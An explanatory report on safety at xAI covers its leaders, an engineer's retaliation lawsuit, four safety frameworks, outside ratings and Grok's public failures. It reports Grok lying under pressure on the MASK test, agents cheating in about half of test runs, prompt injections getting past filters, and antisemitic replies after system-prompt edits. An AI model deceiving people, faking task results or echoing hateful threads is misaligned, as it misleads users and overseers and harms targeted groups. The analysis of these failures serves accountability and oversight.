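# Who is responsible for safety at xAI, and what outsiders say of its practices

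## Who has been in charge of safety at X and xAI?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in July 2023. Musk also runs the rocket maker SpaceX and the car maker Tesla. Years earlier he had helped to found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he presented xAI as a safer alternative to it, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI's main product is Grok, a chatbot that answers questions, writes code, searches the internet and generates images. People use it through its own website and app. They also use it on X, the social network that went by the name Twitter until July 2023, where anyone can put a question to Grok in a public thread and everyone can read the answer.

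Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and at first kept it separate from xAI. The two companies merged in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026. Both dates appear in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. The company then changed its name twice within the year. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) used the name SpaceXAI by late September, and the company has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Kim's court papers and much of the press still use the name xAI.

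"Safety" covers two jobs at X and xAI. Trust and safety means setting and enforcing rules on what users may post or make on a platform, for example by removing threats and suspending accounts. AI safety means keeping an AI model from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through the model's own behaviour. It includes testing a model before release, for example to find out whether it would help someone grow a pathogen, and training it to refuse such requests. Grok's replies on X fall under both jobs because they are model outputs and also posts on a social network, so either team might expect the other to deal with them.

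The terms "system prompt" and "model card" come up often in disputes about Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives a model before the user's message. The developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. A model card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and safeguards.

### Trust and safety at Twitter and X

Yoel Roth headed trust and safety at Twitter when Musk took over. He resigned about two weeks later, on 10 November 2022. In an essay for *The New York Times*, he explained that Musk had made clear he would decide the rules himself, and that a company that makes its policies by edict has little use for a department that exists to make them through a settled process.

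Ella Irwin took over from Roth and stayed until June 2023. She confirmed her resignation to Reuters without giving a reason. She resigned just as Musk publicly overruled Twitter staff who had restricted a film about gender by the Daily Wire, a conservative media company. He called the restriction a mistake.

Neither Roth nor Irwin worked on Grok. Roth left before xAI existed, and Irwin left about a month before the company's public launch and five months before it released the first version of Grok. Their experience is relevant to how Musk treats staff who set limits on content, but it isn't evidence of how xAI tests its models.

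X did not fill Irwin's post at once. Linda Yaccarino, who became chief executive in June 2023, had the trust and safety managers report to her. In April 2024 X promoted Kylie McRoberts to head of safety. Yaccarino left in July 2025, after X and xAI had become a single company.

### Musk's case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk set out his theory of AI safety in interviews and a public audio session on Twitter in the spring and summer of 2023. He said the safest advanced AI would be "maximally truth-seeking", with understanding the universe as its overriding aim. He argued that such an AI would want humanity to survive because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He compared this to humans' attitude to chimpanzees, which we could wipe out but prefer to protect. He also thought that training an AI to give socially acceptable but untrue answers was dangerous because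 it amounted to teaching it to lie.

The usual objection, which the blogger Scott Alexander made at length that July, is that an AI could find humans interesting without caring what happens to them. A biologist may be fascinated by mice and still keep them in cages. An AI that valued humans as objects of study would have a reason to keep some of them around, but no reason to leave them free or happy. Developers also don't know how to give a model one chosen aim and be sure that it has adopted it.

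For a chatbot already in public use, it matters more that a commitment to truth gives no grounds for refusing a question whose accurate answer is dangerous. Correct instructions for making a bomb, for example, are more dangerous than incorrect ones. The complaints Kim says he made inside xAI were largely about this kind of misuse.

### Dan Hendrycks, the outside adviser

Dan Hendrycks is the person most often associated with AI safety at xAI, but so far as is known, he was never in charge of anything there. He is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. In a 2021 forum post, while still a doctoral student at Berkeley, he predicted that Musk would return to building safe advanced AI in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. He did not foresee that Musk would name him xAI's safety adviser. Two months before xAI's launch, his centre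 published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI*.

SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's biography from April 2025, describes him as holding his post at xAI independently, for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that by November 2024 he was also advising Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers.

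Hendrycks's token pay removes the most obvious conflict of interest, a financial stake in xAI's success. It does less to resolve the conflict between his roles, because he runs an organisation that warns the public about AI developers while advising one of them. A company can also point to a well-known adviser whether or not it takes his advice. VentureBeat found that in 2023 his centre received over 90 percent of its funding through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with no tie to Musk.

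Hendrycks has publicly defended xAI at least once. In July 2025, when researchers at rival laboratories criticised the company for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, he replied on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company had not published the results. Kim's account of Hendrycks's work inside xAI that summer is much more critical. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim and Hendrycks were studying Grok's political bias and its unequal treatment of racial groups, and both had pressed Jimmy Ba, the co-founder responsible for research, to adopt stronger safeguards.

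It is not publicly clear whether Hendrycks still advises xAI in late 2026. MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, an undated profile on the site of a research training programme, lists him as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. Kim's lawyers say he was still advising xAI in September 2025. His relationship with the company had become awkward by June 2026, because his centre made Kim its president a week before Kim sued. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) covers the appointment.

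### The co-founders and the safety team

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders, most of them machine-learning researchers from other leading labs. Two of the co-founders are important to the history of its safety work.

Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, ran much of xAI's engineering. On 13 August 2025 he announced that he was leaving to set up Babuschkin Ventures, a firm that would fund AI safety research and invest in start-ups. He traced the decision to a dinner with Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, where Tegmark asked how people could build AI that would let their children flourish. Babuschkin left a month after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, but he did not connect the two events. In his announcement he wrote warmly of Musk and his colleagues and made no complaint about xAI's safety practices.

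Jimmy Ba had the clearest formal claim to be in charge of safety at xAI. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), he led both research and safety there until he announced his exit on 10 February 2026. Those duties can conflict, because a head of research has to produce a competitive model quickly and a head of safety sometimes has to hold a model back. Ba had to settle any such conflict himself or take it to Musk.

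Ba left during a larger exodus. From public posts by those leaving, Nolan counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who left xAI within a few weeks. By then, half of the founding team had left.

The safety team under Ba was already shrinking. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had announced in the preceding weeks that they were leaving: Norman Mu, who led the team for safety in post-training and reasoning; Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape how a finished model responds, including what it refuses. In Kim's complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight allege that most of the safety team left after Ba fired Kim in September 2025. The three departures are consistent with that allegation, but none of the three gave a reason for leaving.

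### Two accounts of what Musk wanted

Former employees have given two descriptions of Musk's part in all this, and on their face they conflict.

The first came out in the week of Ba's departure. Two unnamed former employees told The Verge that colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's emphasis on sexual content and lack of safety standards. One said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The same person said that Musk was deliberately making the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's summary of the interviews, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk gave a different explanation for the exits, writing on X that xAI had reorganised to work faster and had had to part with some people.

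The second account comes from Kim, who gives dates and many details, but it consists entirely of allegations that no court has tested. Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, after asking to speak with Hendrycks and the co-founder Guodong Zhang about the company's approach to risk. He built the software xAI uses to collect training data from its human reviewers. After a promotion that December, he reported directly to Ba. From then on, his lawyers write, he complained repeatedly that safety had too few people and too little support.

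In January 2025 Kim warned Hendrycks and Ba that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. Kim alleges that Ba responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless". He says Ba had earlier told him that "AI will kill us all anyway", so they should build superintelligence as fast as possible. He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing required by European rules, and that Musk had to step in.

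In the complaint's account, therefore, Musk wanted xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and Ba ignored him. It says Musk told Kim on 12 September 2025 that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or marking scheme, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Three days later Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting. Hendrycks objected, Kim says, and Ba had Kim end the call. Kim had been due to present his findings on bias to the leadership that week. On the night of his dismissal he wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no answer.

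The two accounts can be partly reconciled because they mostly concern different things. The Verge's sources were talking about limits on what Grok will say and draw, especially sexual content, while Kim was mainly concerned with weapons and racial bias. A chief executive could dislike limits of that kind and still want tests for the dangers Kim was concerned about. Kim's own lawyers allow for this possibility. They write that Musk's stated goal was for the models to reject anything he saw as "woke", and they blame Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 on clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias.

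Both accounts call for caution. The Verge's sources were anonymous, and "zero safety whatsoever" cannot be literally true, since Kim describes a safety team and worked on it full time from July 2025. Kim is seeking damages, including for shares that he says xAI kept from vesting by firing him, and it helps his case if Ba was defying the owner's instructions. Hendrycks, who would be his most important witness, is now his colleague at the Center for AI Safety. Even Kim's account reflects badly on Musk. In it, Musk doubted by mid-September 2025 that Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models, yet Ba stayed in charge of research and safety for another five months.

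### The lawsuit and the New York hearing

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, but not Musk or Ba personally, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026 (case number 26CV495445). He brings two claims of retaliation under California's Labor Code, and one each of wrongful termination, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gave as background the worldwide outcry months earlier over people using Grok to undress others in photographs.

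California protects an employee who reports what he has reasonable cause to believe is a violation, so Kim can win on retaliation without proving that Grok broke any law. If he shows that his reports contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove, to a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. The outcome of any trial may therefore depend more on why Ba fired Kim than on how safe Grok was. According to the complaint, Hendrycks told Kim by telephone that Ba kept changing his reason.

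xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when asked about the suit, and Claims Journal carried no reply from Ba. Press reports up to late October 2026 mention no ruling.

The company first had to face the allegations before the New York City Council, which called the large AI developers to a hearing on 5 October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath. The council subpoenaed xAI, but the company did not appear. It sent a representative to a second session on 16 October only after a threat of further legal action.

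Kim testified there too. He said that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees (1.5 percent) worked on AI safety training during his time there, as reported in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The figure is his own and is undated, which matters because xAI was hiring so fast. He repeated his claim that his boss had told him safety was useless. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, he also said that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, an allegation that his June complaint does not spell out.

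xAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs. She testified that she knew nothing of Kim's dismissal or of his allegations. By then the lawsuit had been public for four months, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. That is Menin's opinion. An employee in government relations may well know little about a personnel matter, though it is odd for a company to send her unprepared for a hearing at which Kim was also a witness. The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026) quoted the chair of the council's technology committee, Carmen De La Rosa, who said that AI companies had failed to answer basic questions about their guardrails and their protections for whistleblowers.

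### Who holds the duties now

It is not publicly clear who took over Ba's responsibility for safety. xAI's published safety frameworks provide for "risk owners" but do not name them. Musk wrote on X in February 2026 that safety is everyone's job at his companies and that a separate department would serve mainly to reassure outsiders. Some kind of safety team does exist, since Castillo Madrid referred to "her" team at the October hearing. She said it could look into the matter after Menin described using Grok to make a sexualised picture of herself within seconds. Reports of the hearing do not name anyone who leads the team.

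## What has xAI promised on safety, and how do outsiders rate it?

xAI has published four versions of a safety framework, the policy in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it does about them. It had agreed to write one. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies including xAI committed themselves to publishing such policies. By December 2025 four more had joined and twelve companies had a policy in print, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

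### The four frameworks

xAI (2025) released a draft *Risk Management Framework* on 10 February 2025, as a follow-up summit opened in Paris, and reissued it ten days later. In the reissued draft, xAI limited the policy to "future models not currently in development". That left out Grok 3, which came out the same month. It also left out Grok 4, since xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024.

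The draft listed tests of biological, chemical and hacking ability but left the pass marks open. xAI wrote "X%" in place of a number and put an example beside it, such as less than 50 percent lying on MASK, a test of honesty. xAI also proposed to measure whether Grok valued gaining power, spreading systems like itself or protecting its own values from change. It promised an update within three months. The watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out that xAI missed that deadline, 10 May, and Dataconomy covered the finding.

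xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed on 20 August, just over three months late, and set two limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI had built with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. xAI described the points at which it would block someone trying to make a biological weapon, among them planning, getting round supply controls, acquiring the pathogen and carrying out the laboratory work. AI filters watch conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

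In other places the August text was weaker than the draft. xAI dropped the proposed tests for power-seeking and resistance to correction. It had said in the draft that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, but in August it said only that it "may notify" them if it found this warranted. It also kept a clause under which the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Because xAI itself weighs those benefits, the clause could let it release a model that had failed a test.

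xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced this version on 30 December, with both limits and the benefits clause intact. Two days later California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came into force, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. xAI declared that its framework complied and took over the law's definition of catastrophic risk: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. Its own earlier figure had been 100 deaths.

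The newest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI based it on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company added harmful manipulation to its main risks, promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and made acceptable risk a condition of public release. It removed the benefits clause, both numerical limits and the name of every benchmark. xAI refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without stating any, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk it would accept.

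| Version | Restricted biology and chemistry answers | Lying on MASK | Anonymous reporting by staff | Benefits may outweigh a test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | No limit | Example only: under 50% | Promised | Yes |
| August 2025 | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 | Promised | Yes |
| December 2025 | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 | Promised | Yes |
| June 2026 | No limit | No limit | No promise | Clause removed |

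In earlier versions, xAI promised that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and be protected from retaliation. The June text mentions "employee escalation" and lists anonymous channels as one possible way to monitor a released model, but no longer includes that promise. California law still requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and forbids retaliation. The change came three weeks after Kim sued xAI for retaliation, though no public evidence connects the two.

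In all four versions, unnamed "risk owners" are responsible for reducing particular risks. In the draft, xAI planned to appoint one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In the June 2026 version, xAI also doesn't say which person or committee decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### What it takes to pass on honesty

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying is advantageous, asks for its belief separately in a neutral setting, and compares the two responses. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The test has 1,000 questions, so a model that lied on 499 of them would pass. Evasive answers and questions on which the model has no consistent belief also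 count as "not lying", so the model need not have told the truth on the other 501.

xAI reported a rate of 43 percent for Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, the rate was 49 percent when the model reasoned before answering and 46 percent when it answered directly. On 1,000 questions, a rate of 49 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A different sample of similar questions could easily have put Grok 4.1 over the limit. xAI wrote in the same card that honesty training reduces how often Grok 4.1 lies, but the model still lied more often than Grok 4.

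A week after the August framework appeared, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, which was above the framework's limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, pointed this out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). xAI treated the concern as not applying to agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Stein-Perlman replied that the framework made no exception for it. Coding agents can run commands and change files, so they are an odd case to exempt from a limit on loss of control.

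His larger objection was to the test itself. In the newsletter version of the same essay, he wrote that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning the danger that a capable model pursues aims its developers did not intend, with disastrous results. MASK tests whether a model will lie when a scenario pushes it to, but not whether it would sabotage work, copy itself to another server or resist being shut down. A model with hidden aims would also have a reason to answer honestly whenever it recognised a test. xAI concedes part of this in its 2025 frameworks, where it warns that models may behave differently if they can tell they are being tested.

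xAI has a reasonable case for measuring honesty, since people will find it harder to oversee a model that lies readily. That supports MASK as one test among several. From August 2025 until June 2026, however, it was the only test with a numerical limit that xAI applied to loss of control.

Later scores look much better, but xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, gives 27 percent on "a modified version" of MASK. By July xAI was using a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67 percent on it, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.90 percent. There is a case for the new grading, since a model that plays a character on request isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. But xAI gave no score for either model under the old grading, so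 outsiders can't tell how much of the fall reflects a more honest model. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI also called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which means the old limit no longer works as a limit.

The biology and chemistry limit is harder to check. Stein-Perlman noted in September 2025 that xAI had not said whether Grok 4 met it. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions, which is within the limit. When the questions came with a prompt injection, text written to trick the system, the filter missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry. The model can still refuse questions the filter misses, so it may answer a smaller share than these figures. xAI never specified whether its limit also applied to questions disguised to evade the filter.

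### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, a day after the chatbot's "MechaHitler" replies on X. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said that other leading labs at least tested their models beforehand and documented what they found.

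The substance of both men's criticism holds up. xAI published its Grok 4 card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and named the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60 percent on a practical virology test on which human experts average 22 percent. Both critics worked for competitors whose own records were imperfect. That spring, Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

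The card also doesn't show how safe Grok 4 was in July. xAI tested the versions "now available" in August, with a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it. Stein-Perlman found that xAI had apparently added these instructions only in late August. xAI reported in the card that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in a six-language test set. In the Grok 4.1 card three months later, xAI admitted that it had mistakenly scored only the English requests. Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of the harmful requests when tested in all six languages.

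xAI now says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. Its record in 2026 is better than in 2025, though uneven. The Grok 4.20 card includes an automated audit for sabotage and other bad behaviour, and mentions outside testers without naming them. It also contains some poor results. Grok 4.20 went along with 30 percent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of models acting as agents, where xAI had reported 14 percent for Grok 4. Prompt injections succeeded 33 percent of the time in another test, up from 2 percent. Neither of the limits then in force covered these behaviours.

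Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, and its card is dated 14 July. The Grok 4.6 card followed on 12 August. In it, xAI states that the model scores below the "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge in its framework, but the public framework contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, about three times the expert average, so if xAI does have a threshold for that test, it must be higher than that.

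xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. The launch announcement, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), has a short passage on safety. It describes an "entirely new safeguard stack" and reports that the model let through only 3.3 percent of risky requests on the company's own cybersecurity test. It gives no honesty score.

### Outside ratings

The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Max Tegmark heads. A panel of independent experts grades each company on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. An A is worth about 4 points and an F close to zero. xAI received a D (1.23) in summer 2025 and another D that winter. In July 2026 it fell to an F (0.65), ranking seventh of nine companies, and the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team".

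That finding fits the departures in early 2026, but it is based only on what the institute could see. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so it may have lost marks for work it does but did not report. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI released its newest framework and the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Hostility to Musk probably does not explain the grade, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

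SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' written plans for managing risk. In July 2025 it gave xAI 18 percent, based only on a draft plan, against 35 for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta and 20 for Google DeepMind. A wider comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent. The median was about 18 percent, so xAI's weaknesses were partly shared across the industry.

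Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* awards a point for each specified item that the company discloses. In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100, tying with the image company Midjourney for last place among the companies rated. It received no point, for example, on the item about the main sources of user data in training.

All these scores depend largely on what a company publishes, so a developer could raise them by writing a better policy and then ignoring it, or lose marks by testing carefully but keeping the results private. Testing the product itself avoids that problem. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Grok in January and found that it produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even with "Kids Mode" on. A policy review focused on weapons and loss of control would not have found this.

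The December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan records how often AI agents cheat at tasks across 25 scenarios. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, in 62.8 percent.

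This does not contradict xAI's claim that Grok 4.7 is its best model at refusing dangerous requests, because a model can refuse a request for malware and still fake the result of a legitimate job. But cheating is more relevant than MASK to whether people can rely on an agent they aren't watching, and xAI's newest rated model is far behind its main competitors' best on this measure. The tracker cannot show how much harm the cheating would do outside the test, or whether xAI knew about it before release.

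### Support for some laws, lawsuits against others

Musk has called for AI regulation for years, and in August 2024 he wrote on X that supporting California's SB 1047 was a "tough call" but that the state should probably pass it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The transparency act that xAI cites in its December 2025 framework is the milder successor to SB 1047.

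xAI took a similar line in Europe. The EU's code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 xAI said that it would sign only the safety chapter. It called other requirements harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright still apply to xAI, which has to show by other means that it meets them.

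In the United States, xAI has sued over state AI laws that address issues other than catastrophic risk. At the end of December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. That same week it attached a disclosure under the law to its new safety framework, describing its data in broad terms such as "publicly available Internet data". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending, and the US Justice Department sided with xAI. The company is not known to have sued over California's law on catastrophic risk.

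## Why did Grok's replies go wrong, and how did xAI explain it?

Grok's best-known failures in text are public replies on X that were false, politically slanted or antisemitic. xAI has blamed most of them on faulty instructions rather than on the model. To judge that explanation, it helps to know what Grok reads before it answers.

### How one line can change every answer

When someone tags @grok in a post, xAI's software gives the model a single text containing the system prompt, the thread, any posts or web pages found by a search, and the user's question. The model writes its reply from all of this. Because the bot uses the same system prompt for everyone, an edit to that prompt changes its replies to all users at once. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said that "a single sentence can fundamentally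 change the way these systems respond to people".

The New York Times tested the effect by asking Grok political questions under successive versions of its prompt, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. After xAI told Grok in early July 2025 to give "politically incorrect" answers, Grok began to say that the left had been linked to more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a prompt can shift the leanings a model learned in training without fully overriding them.

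The posts Grok reads also affect its replies. If it treats a post as a reliable source, it may repeat a false claim with confidence, and a hostile thread can draw out a hostile reply. Users can also hide instructions in a post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *No Grok No* that a screenshot of a bad reply may therefore leave out part of what caused it.

### The ballot deadlines of 2024

An early failure involved no known change to the prompt. Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, and within hours Grok told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, but all nine could still change the names on their ballots.

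Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, complained to Musk in a letter that the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but copies of its wrong answer reached millions of people on several networks. The secretaries accepted that any chatbot makes mistakes, but pointed out that Grok had repeated this one until 31 July, ten days after it first appeared. They asked X to direct voters to CanIVote.org, a site run by election officials.

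X added a notice above Grok's election answers directing people to Vote.gov, and the secretaries of state welcomed it, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* (2024). X did not respond to a request for comment, and it did not name a cause or blame anyone.

### The unapproved edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025 users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, and what instructions it was following in answering. The instructions included a line to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin, speaking for xAI, blamed the line on an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said the employee had meant to help but had not asked anyone,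 and that Musk was not involved. He also said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, but not how long it had been in place. Euronews (2025) confirmed the reversal and found that Grok now answered the disinformation question with "Elon Musk".

Babuschkin said the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt. But by his own account, one employee could change what Grok told the public about xAI's owner without anyone's approval, and the employee's previous job does not explain why xAI allowed this.

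On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. Part of the instruction behind these replies applied "even if the query is unrelated", according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. In one reply Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned a court ruling that dismissed it as imagined. The edit affected what Grok talked about more than what it concluded. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

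VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's eventual statement. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing its code review. It did not name the person. Many people suspected Musk because of the hour, and he had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but no public evidence shows that he made the change. xAI blamed the same edit for a reply in which Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

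xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that no employee could alter a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, thought that publication could be a positive step, or else "transparency theater that ends quickly", as DiResta put it in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. The promises faced a serious test within two months.

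### The "MechaHitler" replies of July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend xAI edited Grok's published prompt. In the May version, xAI had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. It now told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to Fortune (2025). xAI also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. One user quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that xAI had also removed lines advising caution about posts on X and search results.

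The worst replies came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", it named Hitler, and in another reply it described sending people to camps as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a 1992 video game. Members of Congress later wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

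xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 that afternoon, Pacific time, and removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day. Musk then gave several explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He also blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The foundation model is the underlying model, which learns from huge amounts of text before anyone writes a prompt for it.

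xAI's own explanation came late on Friday 11 July with an apology for Grok's "horrific behavior", which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the statement, includes the full technical account. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some code that prepares the bot's input. The update brought back a set of old instructions and added them to what Grok read. They stayed there for 16 hours.

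To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. It blamed three instructions. The first was that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok play along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

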